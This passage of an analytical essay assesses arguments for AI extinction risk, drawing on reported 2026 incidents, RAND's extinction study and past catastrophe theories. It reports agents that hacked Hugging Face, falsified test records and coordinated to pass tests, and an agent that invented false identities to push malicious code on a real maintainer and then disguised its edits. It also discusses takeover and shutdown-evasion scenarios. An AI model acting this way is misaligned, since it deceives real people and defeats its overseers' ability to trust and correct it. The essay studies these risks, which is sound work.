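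The agents were also fairly well organised. One sent hundreds of assignments, and it and others recruited agents for experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' chances of passing. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined wrote about tampering with those records, and about 7% falsified some of the output in them, though only in small tests. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators searched for such cases, and a typical example of the worst was an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

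Claims about the agents' motives call for caution. The investigators had some 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators could not question. The investigators found several errors by the reading agents and say they cannot rule out deliberate deception.

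Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to a model's motives. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. The Hugging Face attackers, however, did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning even while they falsified other records, which makes that reasoning somewhat more credible. Doubts about their motive also don't change the fact that the attack took place.

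### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI had a smaller incident in the same month. It had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

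In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

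Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs, but this doesn't show that they are safe. If they took such actions in 5% of runs, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no case in 44.

The 21% is not very reliable either, because the nine runs in which agents misbehaved were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, which also left public messages inviting others to collaborate. Later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

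AISI accepts part of the blame. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. But the error does not explain every case, since in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the information it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also doesn't know how far the agent believed the situation was fictional. Such a belief would make the behaviour less sinister, but the maintainer was still a real person.

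The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt by developers to show off how powerful their new tools are. That explanation doesn't fit AISI's incident well, because AISI doesn't sell the models and had to admit that nobody was monitoring the test in a way that would have caught the problem sooner.

| | Public-transport experiment | Hugging Face attack | AISI's test |
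|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Achieve the goal at all costs | Use only the specified flaw | Solve the challenge, with no explicit ban on deceiving people online |
| Real targets | None | Hugging Face and others | Maintainers and users of public software |
| What encouraged the behaviour | The instructions, and a story with a harmful shortcut in it | Impossible tasks and contact with other agents | A hard task, open internet access and, in some runs, faulty instructions |
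| Harm | None | Exposure of private data | None found |

The complaint about contrived stories is therefore much weaker against the 2026 incidents, but the complaint about missing controls still applies to both. The records OpenAI selected for METR came mainly from agents that had used the message board, so METR cannot say how often agents with solvable tasks and no message board would have behaved similarly.

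### What the incidents add to each premise

The main new evidence for premise 1 is that the ExploitGym agents pursued a goal for days, broke it into parts and delegated the parts to other agents. Before then, Hadshar could reasonably wonder whether AI systems pursued goals consistently enough for power-seeking to arise. The agents also hacked into a real company's systems, and Carlsmith lists hacking as a source of real power.

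But premise 1 requires better-than-human skill, and METR did not compare the agents with expert hackers. It also requires an accurate understanding of the consequences of resisting control, and the agents were badly wrong about a much simpler question, whether anyone would check how they got their answers.

On premise 3, the incidents confirm that leading developers have not solved specification gaming, and that it no longer happens mostly in toy environments. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every advanced model AISI had tested for cheating had cheated. Developers have good commercial reasons to stop this, so their failure to do so is some evidence that the problem is hard to solve.

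It remains unclear how hard it is to meet Carlsmith's standard of safety, which covers only what a system does after deployment. Most of the Hugging Face attackers were copies of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and in both tests the evaluators had switched off filters that the public versions have. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A developer could argue that the released product, with its filters, meets Carlsmith's standard. A critic could reply that companies increasingly use such models internally, where an agent may have more access and fewer filters than the agents customers use.

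The evidence for premise 4 has changed the most since 2023. Hadshar found no real case of misaligned power-seeking then, but there is now at least one. The ExploitGym agents obtained other people's credentials, administrator rights and access to outside computers to pass a test, despite instructions to use only the specified flaw. This behavior fits Carlsmith's definition of misalignment because it arose from a problem with the agents' goal: they pursued a passing score instead of an honest solution.

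However, the case is far smaller in scale than what premise 4 describes, which is roughly a trillion dollars of damage from deployed systems. It shows that the relevant kind of behaviour exists, but it is very weak evidence of how large that behaviour could become.

### Whether the systems have stable goals

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". A commenter on the essay proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. AISI explains its own incident similarly, saying that nobody told the agent to deceive and that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

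This explanation gives little reassurance, because the thesis of instrumental convergence is that a system would seek power as a means to some ordinary goal. If an agent breaks into a company to pass a test, that counts in favour of the thesis. The explanation does rule out a secret hatred of humanity, but the argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on one.

It is less clear whether the agents had a stable goal. Hundreds of them worked towards the same end for days, which suggests that they did. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so this was not an isolated case. But the 700 agents do not provide 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they were copies of two models, had tasks of the same type and read one another's messages. They were also a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI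 had launched, though many of the others may never have found the message board.

Some of what the agents did is also hard to reconcile with a simple desire for a high score. To help the group, agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances. Some of these agents expected to fail anyway and had little to lose. Others may have treated requests from fellow agents as instructions, since one researcher told METR that they had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations. When Hugging Face cut off their access, the remaining agents that METR quotes resisted little. A couple decided to wait, and another told the message board that its credentials no longer worked.

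The evidence suggests that AI systems can hold a goal for the length of a task, but it doesn't yet show that they carry goals from one task to the next, as a schemer would have to. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions that would help most: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

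Goals that last only as long as a task could still be enough for premise 4, because some tasks are long. A system that runs a company's computers for a year would have plenty of time to acquire power if it pursued that task as single-mindedly as the ExploitGym agents pursued theirs.

### El Louadi and self-improvement

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody has observed any step in the classic progression from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. In the sixty years since I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, he says, there has been no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no intractable lethal misalignment. He thinks talk of extinction distracts from unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

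He wrote in November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents there acted autonomously and at least partly strategically, so that part of his claim now needs qualification. He is still right that no AI system has tried to kill everyone, but this is weak evidence because no system so far could have succeeded. The sixty years are also weaker evidence than they seem, since for most of that time computers would have failed to improve themselves whether Good was right or wrong.

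Self-improvement is not one of the seven premises, and Carlsmith's argument would work even if humans designed the systems entirely by themselves. But Hubinger fears a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, and an early date for extinction is much harder to defend without self-improvement.

El Louadi gives several arguments that recursive self-improvement is not happening. Systems that try to improve themselves make small gains for one or two rounds and then stall. Human researchers devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025. Performance has risen smoothly with computing power, without suddenly accelerating. Progress is also getting more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in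 2025.

El Louadi's point about human designers was a good one when he made it, but his two graphs are much less convincing. No model can score above 100% on MMLU, so yearly gains of 16 points had to end soon however fast AI was improving. Higher spending doesn't show that AI isn't helping with research, because companies also spend more on research when it becomes more productive. El Louadi calculated the smooth curve from the growth in computing power, using a known scaling law, rather than plotting measured performance. The curve could not have shown an acceleration from better algorithms, even if there had been one.

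Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback directly. They ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, without more researchers or more computing power. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a system to a given level, and their basic model depends on three quantities:

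- *a* is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the rate of further improvement. It is below 1 if ideas get harder to find, and in industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1.
- *b* is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities.
- *c* is the percentage by which a 1% gain in capabilities raises the rate of improvement, because AI helps with the research.

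Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so AI helps with its own development, but growth in efficiency still slows down unless people add more researchers or chips. If better coding agents raise *c* to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up. In this model, AI can therefore do a great deal of AI research without an explosion. An explosion does not follow from machines being able to design better machines if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

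Cunningham and colleagues use an index of AI capabilities from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They calculate that it would do so if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They call this a rough calculation and think the figure has been rising.

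On these numbers, El Louadi is right that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun. But he treats the feedback as absent, when it is estimated at 60% of the required strength and growing. The feedback may stop growing. Even very capable AI could have to wait for experiments to run, for chips and power stations, or for human judgement about which ideas to pursue. AI might also become very good at the narrow job of optimising AI research while improving much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues neither predict self-sustaining acceleration in the near future nor rule it out.

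### Far more capable systems

None of the incidents directly shows how a far more capable system would behave, so any conclusion about that is an extrapolation. A few older results suggest that the problem could grow. Hadshar cites experiments in which larger language models were more likely to flatter their users and to express a desire for power. In another study, researchers deliberately gave agents flawed goals, and the more capable agents strayed further from what the researchers had intended. Sometimes their behavior changed suddenly as capability increased, and testing weaker systems would be least useful for predicting such a change.

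AISI's experience suggests the same. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it had never before seen an agent target real people with social engineering. But the new test, which had a faulty prompt, differed from the old ones in too many ways to attribute the change to capability alone.

El Louadi, by contrast, says that standard techniques have reduced the measured rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year, though he cites no figures. Even if he is right about the rate, the danger may not have fallen. If failures became ten times rarer while companies ran a hundred times as many agents, there would be ten times as many failures, and each might do more damage because the agents would be more capable.

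More capable agents would probably overcome some of what limited the damage in 2026. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent might have convinced the maintainer. But the agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they mistakenly thought someone was checking their answers. Agents that understood their situation better would have submitted their false answers without attacking Hugging Face. They would still have been cheating, and OpenAI might not have noticed.

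Extrapolation would be better supported if researchers gave successive generations of models the same tasks, in both solvable and impossible versions. Both investigations had other aims. AISI designed its test to compare two simulated networks, and METR set out to explain a single attack.

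## The step from losing control to extinction

Today's AI systems cannot make humanity lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Premise 5 (power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity) and premise 7 (disempowerment ends in everyone's death) therefore concern unprecedented events and have much less direct evidence than premises 1 to 4.

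### Disempowerment, mass death and extinction

Axios points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Academics blur the terms too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. It describes Carlsmith's scenarios as ones in which disempowerment ultimately leads to extinction, although his report allows for people surviving without power.

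Disempowerment does not require mass death. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), published by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could take control after killing only a tiny share of the population. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. The example is less helpful on permanence, which premise 5 also requires. The Netherlands was free again five years later because other countries defeated the occupier, but if all of humanity lost power, no other country would be left to help.

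Mass death does not require disempowerment either, since the survivors of a war or plague might still govern themselves. It is also far from extinction. If a disaster killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people, 830,000 would still be alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

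Showing that AI could disempower humanity requires evidence about whether people could still correct or outcompete it. Showing that it could kill billions requires evidence about weapons, disease and infrastructure. Showing that it would kill everyone also requires explaining what would happen to people on remote islands, and why a system that humans could no longer threaten would not leave some of them alone.

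### RAND's attempt to find a scenario

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer and two colleagues studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single sound scenario would refute the hypothesis, but it would have to end in extinction and not only the collapse of society.

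They examined what it would take for nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate to kill every human. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. This contradicts the common belief, repeated by Scripps News, that existing nuclear weapons could end all human life.

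The team was less sure about pathogens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the team could not determine whether they present a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but the team judged that deliberate geoengineering could in principle, and called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team was unsure what part AI would play.

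The team also listed four things that an AI would need in order to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing
- the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer says that an AI would fail without all four, but that someone could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that "it is not absurd" to say AI could do it. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. That position depends on how he weighs the benefits against the risks, so someone could accept all the study's findings on the three routes and still disagree with it.

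The study is the most careful attempt so far to test premise 7 against physical facts, and it weakens the view that a large enough disaster would naturally lead to extinction. But it supports critics less than its reputation suggests. The researchers expected to find no extinction scenario, but found one they could not rule out and another that might refute their hypothesis. They note that an adversary could combine several methods, and that a population that survived one catastrophe would be much more vulnerable to the next. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, adds that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans had they happened today.

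### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods humans already know. It also argues, against RAND, that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone while people could still resist. It could take control first, then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In a comment under the article, the Observatory adds that the AI would have billions of years.

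A reasonable objection to using the RAND study against premise 5 is that RAND examined how hard it is to kill everyone, and taking control might be far easier. The study also treats some ways AI could contribute to nuclear war as serious risks. According to the Los Angeles Times, the study found that safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if governments built AI into the chain of decisions or if a system gained unauthorised access.

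The objection gives much less support to premise 7. It shows that an AI in control *could* take its time killing everyone, which hardly anyone would dispute, but the premise is that it *would* kill everyone. An argument that allows billions of years also can't support Coxon's warning of deaths by the end of the decade. One reader of the Observatory's article complained that it moved the goalposts, and another that it "could have done with a concrete example".

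RAND and the defenders disagree about whether an AI would have to want people dead to cause extinction. RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible by any of the three routes it examined unless someone deliberately sought it. Soares told Scripps News that no malice is necessary. If escaped AI systems don't care about people and have any goal that more computers would help them achieve, he expects them to "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". Humans have exterminated many species in roughly this way, by using the land those species lived on.

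The two views are compatible, because RAND didn't examine a world that machines had rebuilt for their own purposes. But Soares's version depends on three demanding conditions. The systems would need goals so open-ended that they would use up the whole planet pursuing them, which is a much stronger assumption than that they seek some power. They would need the industry to do it. And they would have to care so little about people that they wouldn't set aside even a small refuge. If a few thousand people are enough to continue the species, a slight preference for keeping some alive might prevent extinction, though it would not prevent an appalling catastrophe. Nobody knows whether a badly trained system would have that preference, and this alone makes it hard to treat premise 7 as nearly certain.

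### The demand for a scenario

Marcus asks how superintelligent machines would get from seeking power to wiping out humanity, even if nobody could turn them off. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt at an answer he has seen, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

Experts in the relevant fields have similar complaints. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor, told Scripps News that making a working virus is like assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the model. He added that information about chemical weapons is not secret, and that attacks are rare because laws and controls on supplies already work well. Heidy Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, says that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons.

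Some researchers who take the risk seriously agree that details are missing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that people mostly describe extinction risks in comparatively vague terms, with a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could progress from its current abilities to posing a catastrophic threat. Coxon has admitted that specific scenarios are hard to convey, and wrote on X that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity.

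Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has tried harder than most to describe possible futures in detail, working on the reports *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Scripps News found that even his most optimistic scenario, with a global agreement on AI and people settling in space, ends with machines taking over at "some vague juncture". A reader who doubts premise 5 will want more detail about that takeover.

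Business Today reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone based on present capabilities. Coxon and Hubinger would probably agree, since both were worried about future systems, which a scenario limited to today's AI would leave out. But a scenario that assumes future AI will have the abilities needed to kill everyone would not persuade anyone who doubts that it will.

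### Losing to a stronger player

When critics ask for a scenario, defenders often answer with a comparison to chess. A beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves, and if he could foresee them, he would be as good as the grandmaster. Soares makes the same point when he says he worries about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with weapons more advanced than ours. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026) calls this an annoying catch-22, because only a superintelligence could supply the scenario.

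The logic is fine, and in chess we can even say how confident the prediction should be. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their past results, a player who is rated *d* points above an opponent can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected share of 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. Calculating these figures doesn't require analysing any positions. But the ratings depend on an enormous number of past games, and humanity has never had a contest with a superintelligence, so there is no value to use for the lead, *d*.

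Chess also has fixed rules that favour skill. Both players start with the same pieces, see the whole board, and can win only in ways that they know in advance. If the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, the advantage can disappear, and players had to learn from experience how many pieces make up for a given difference in skill. An AI would start with no factories, power stations or army of its own, but it might have advantages that no chess player has, such as the ability to copy itself. We don't know how these would balance out, and we can't work it out from intelligence alone. CNA criticises a similar scenario for confusing intelligence with power, since planning permission, courts and protesters can obstruct even very clever people.

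A defender could reply that the lack of rules makes things worse for humans, because the AI could win in ways that nobody had thought to guard against. That is true, but the lack of rules also gives people more options, such as refusing to build the AI, so the result is harder to predict in both directions.

Even if the chess analogy worked perfectly, it would support only premise 5. A player wins at chess by trapping the king, usually while the loser still has many pieces on the board. Losing to a stronger player is a good comparison for losing control, but it isn't evidence about whether extinction would follow.

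### Why detail makes a story less likely

Critics are right to want detail, but a detailed scenario can't be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The claim that AI kills everyone after taking over a robot factory can't be more likely than the claim that AI kills everyone, because the first can be true only if the second is. Adding more details can't make the story more likely either, since each one could be wrong.

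People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

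CNA lists five extinction scenarios from vaguest to most precise and argues that this is also roughly their order from least to most probable. That can be right only if the first scenario, that we will never know how AI would cause extinction, excludes the more precise ones. If it means that AI would cause extinction by some method or other, it includes all the others and must be at least as probable as any of them.

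Xing calls it handwaving when defenders give no details, but a scenario with many details is almost certainly false as told. Defenders can fairly ask critics to treat a scenario as an example of how extinction could happen, so that a fault in one does not refute the rest. A good example can also legitimately raise the confidence of someone who had thought that no method could work. But defenders should not substitute a vivid story for evidence, and the claim that some method would work is not probable merely because it covers many methods.

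RAND's list of four requirements may be a better way to be specific. A requirement that many scenarios share doesn't add a detail that could turn out wrong, and researchers can check whether AI systems are getting closer to meeting it. For example, they could study how well AI deceives people, or how long a data centre would run without staff. Such studies would come closer than another story to the chain of physical evidence Xing wants for legislation.

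### Checkpoints for intervention

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues center an argument on the last of RAND's requirements, surviving without human maintainers. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction, which killed off many species more intelligent than plants. They say one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or habitat.

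None of these applies to current AI. AI does not compete with us for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It cannot physically hunt us, and people control its effect on the climate. A superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people as much as people need plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity. It could safely treat people as superfluous only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything that connects them ran without us. Richards and colleagues think the path to such an economy will be long, partly because robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and that each major step will give people a chance to intervene. They accept that extinction is possible, but consider it very unlikely.

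Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it from several authors. It says that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing a series of checkpoints, and that people can intervene at each:

- whether to build a superintelligence at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
- whether to automate the whole economy
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
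- whether to shut it down once it becomes a threat

Steven Pinker relies on the first when he says that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is to not build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, relied on the last in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he worries more about misuse.

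Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints are unpromising once a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into other systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so much that shutting it down would cause chaos.

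This is a strong reply to Schmidt, but a weaker one to the argument about dependence. A superintelligence that hacked a power company would still need people to repair the turbines. It might pay, trick or threaten them into doing so, but it would have to keep them alive. Its dependence on humans therefore gives some protection against extinction but very little against disempowerment, since a ruler can depend completely on workers who have no say. According to *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo*, from the Czech news site Volný, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence says that a truly clever AI would realise that it and humanity depend on each other, but this is reassuring only while the AI still needs people.

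Soares expects AI to stop depending on people once robots can build energy infrastructure, factories and more robots. He has Elon Musk's plans in mind, though Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for bringing a humanoid robot to market. Soares told Scripps News that humanity would at some point "silently cross the point of no return". If nobody noticed the crossing, there would be no clear moment to stop. But building millions of robots is hard to hide, and the likelier problem is that everyone would see the robots and want them because they were useful.

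Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop. New models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, and developers still understand little about how the models work. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. By September 2026, however, several executives had endorsed slowing down, the Los Angeles Times reports.

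The argument's conclusion is that people *can* prevent the disaster. Most defenders of the extinction claim would agree, since they give warnings to help prevent it. To count against premise 5, the argument would have to show that people will use at least one of these opportunities in time.

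## Theories of catastrophe that came before the data

People have acted on a theory of catastrophe in time at least once. In the late 1970s, the United States and Sweden banned most spray cans containing chemicals that two chemists had predicted would destroy the ozone layer, years before anyone found a hole in it. Other theories of catastrophe proved wrong, never faced a direct test, or lost the support of the person who proposed them. These cases help show how far to trust such a theory before there is data to test it.

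### Igniting the atmosphere

While the United States was building the first atomic bombs, some of its physicists asked whether an explosion could set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if a bomb made the air hot enough to start fusion, the reaction might heat the surrounding air and spread around the world. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

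Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which radiate energy that escapes because air is so transparent to it. The physicists therefore had to compare the energy gained and lost at each temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at these energies, so the three exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that the nuclei react every time they touch. They also considered hydrogen, because a bomb over the sea might raise clouds of steam, and decided that it would add little. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was only about 1.6, which they found disquieting.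 Reaching that ratio, however, would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then considering.

The physics of radiation was well established, and laboratories could measure the reaction rates. The three asked for more work of this kind because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By then the United States had exploded its first bombs, relying on earlier versions of the calculation. Neither those explosions nor the hundreds of atmospheric tests that followed ignited the air.

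A later test shows how this kind of reasoning can go wrong. On 1 March 1954, the American bomb Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted 4 to 8. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers understood the underlying theory, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

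Bravo was roughly two to four times as powerful as predicted, and an error of that size in the rate at which air reacts would have exceeded a safety margin of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair, because Bravo's designers gave a best estimate, while Konopinski and his colleagues calculated a worst case. But exaggerating the known reactions protects only against bad measurements of them, not against a reaction that nobody thought to include.

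### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. The amount in the air roughly matched the total ever produced, which suggested that nothing near the ground was removing them.

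Molina and Rowland worked out what would happen when the gases drifted upwards. Above about 20 kilometres, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off the molecule. The chlorine then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom to destroy another. The chemists estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that at constant emissions their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. They also warned that the damage would keep growing for some time after emissions stopped, because the gases take years to reach the stratosphere. Waiting to see the damage before cutting emissions would therefore have made it worse.

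Researchers could check nearly every step without waiting for a catastrophe. They could measure the reactions in a laboratory and the gases in the air. In 1976 a balloon-borne instrument detected chlorine monoxide, the product of the first reaction, in the stratosphere. A British Antarctic Survey team reported the ozone hole in 1985. Governments adopted an international convention that year and in September 1987 agreed on a protocol to control CFC emissions, as Rowland recounts in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987). Concentrations of some CFCs had already peaked by the time of Rowland's Nobel lecture, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)* (1996), but he still expected large ozone losses in the Antarctic spring until the middle of the 21st century.

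The theory was right about chlorine but did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had written that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles. Reactions on cloud particles turned out to make the Antarctic losses so severe. A critic in 1974 could fairly have called the model incomplete, but would have been wrong to conclude that it overstated the danger.

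### Nuclear winter

The theory of nuclear winter also began with something measurable. The astronomer Carl Sagan and two NASA scientists calculated how far the dust from a large volcanic eruption should cool the Earth. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the magazine Parade, that the calculated cooling was generally a fraction of a degree and agreed well with real measurements. The three then joined Richard Turco, who studied the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman to apply such models to a nuclear war.

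The five published *Nuclear winter* in the journal Science in December 1983. They simulated wars of several thousand megatons, in which dust from explosions and smoke from fires would surround the Earth within one to two weeks. In many of these wars, average daylight fell to a few per cent of normal. In their 1990 reappraisal, *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues restated the original estimates that land surfaces would cool by 10 to 25°C on average and the interiors of continents by as much as 30 to 35°C. They had offered these as first-order estimates, using a year's average sunlight and treating land and sea separately.

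Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) criticised scientists for publicising the idea before the journal article came out. This is a fair complaint about their conduct, but it doesn't affect how much smoke a burning city makes. Sagan (1983) immediately drew a policy conclusion, calling for nuclear arsenals to be cut to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. Arsenals have shrunk greatly since, though probably more because the Cold War ended than because of the theory.

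In 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan had warned that the smoke could rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests were unharmed. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

The failure is some evidence against nuclear winter, because that theory also depends on smoke rising above the height at which rain washes it out. It does not refute the theory, because hundreds of separate oil fires may lift smoke less effectively than a single burning city, and nobody has seen a modern city burn after a nuclear attack.

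Later models have not settled the matter. In the mid-1980s, three-dimensional models that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans gave milder cooling, and some researchers began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Since 2007, models in which sunlight warms the smoke and lifts it higher have again produced severe cooling that lasts for years. However, researchers at Los Alamos calculated in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send much less smoke that high than those models assume. Researchers now disagree mainly about how much would burn and how far the smoke would rise, and much less about the physics of blocked sunlight.

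### Black holes in a collider

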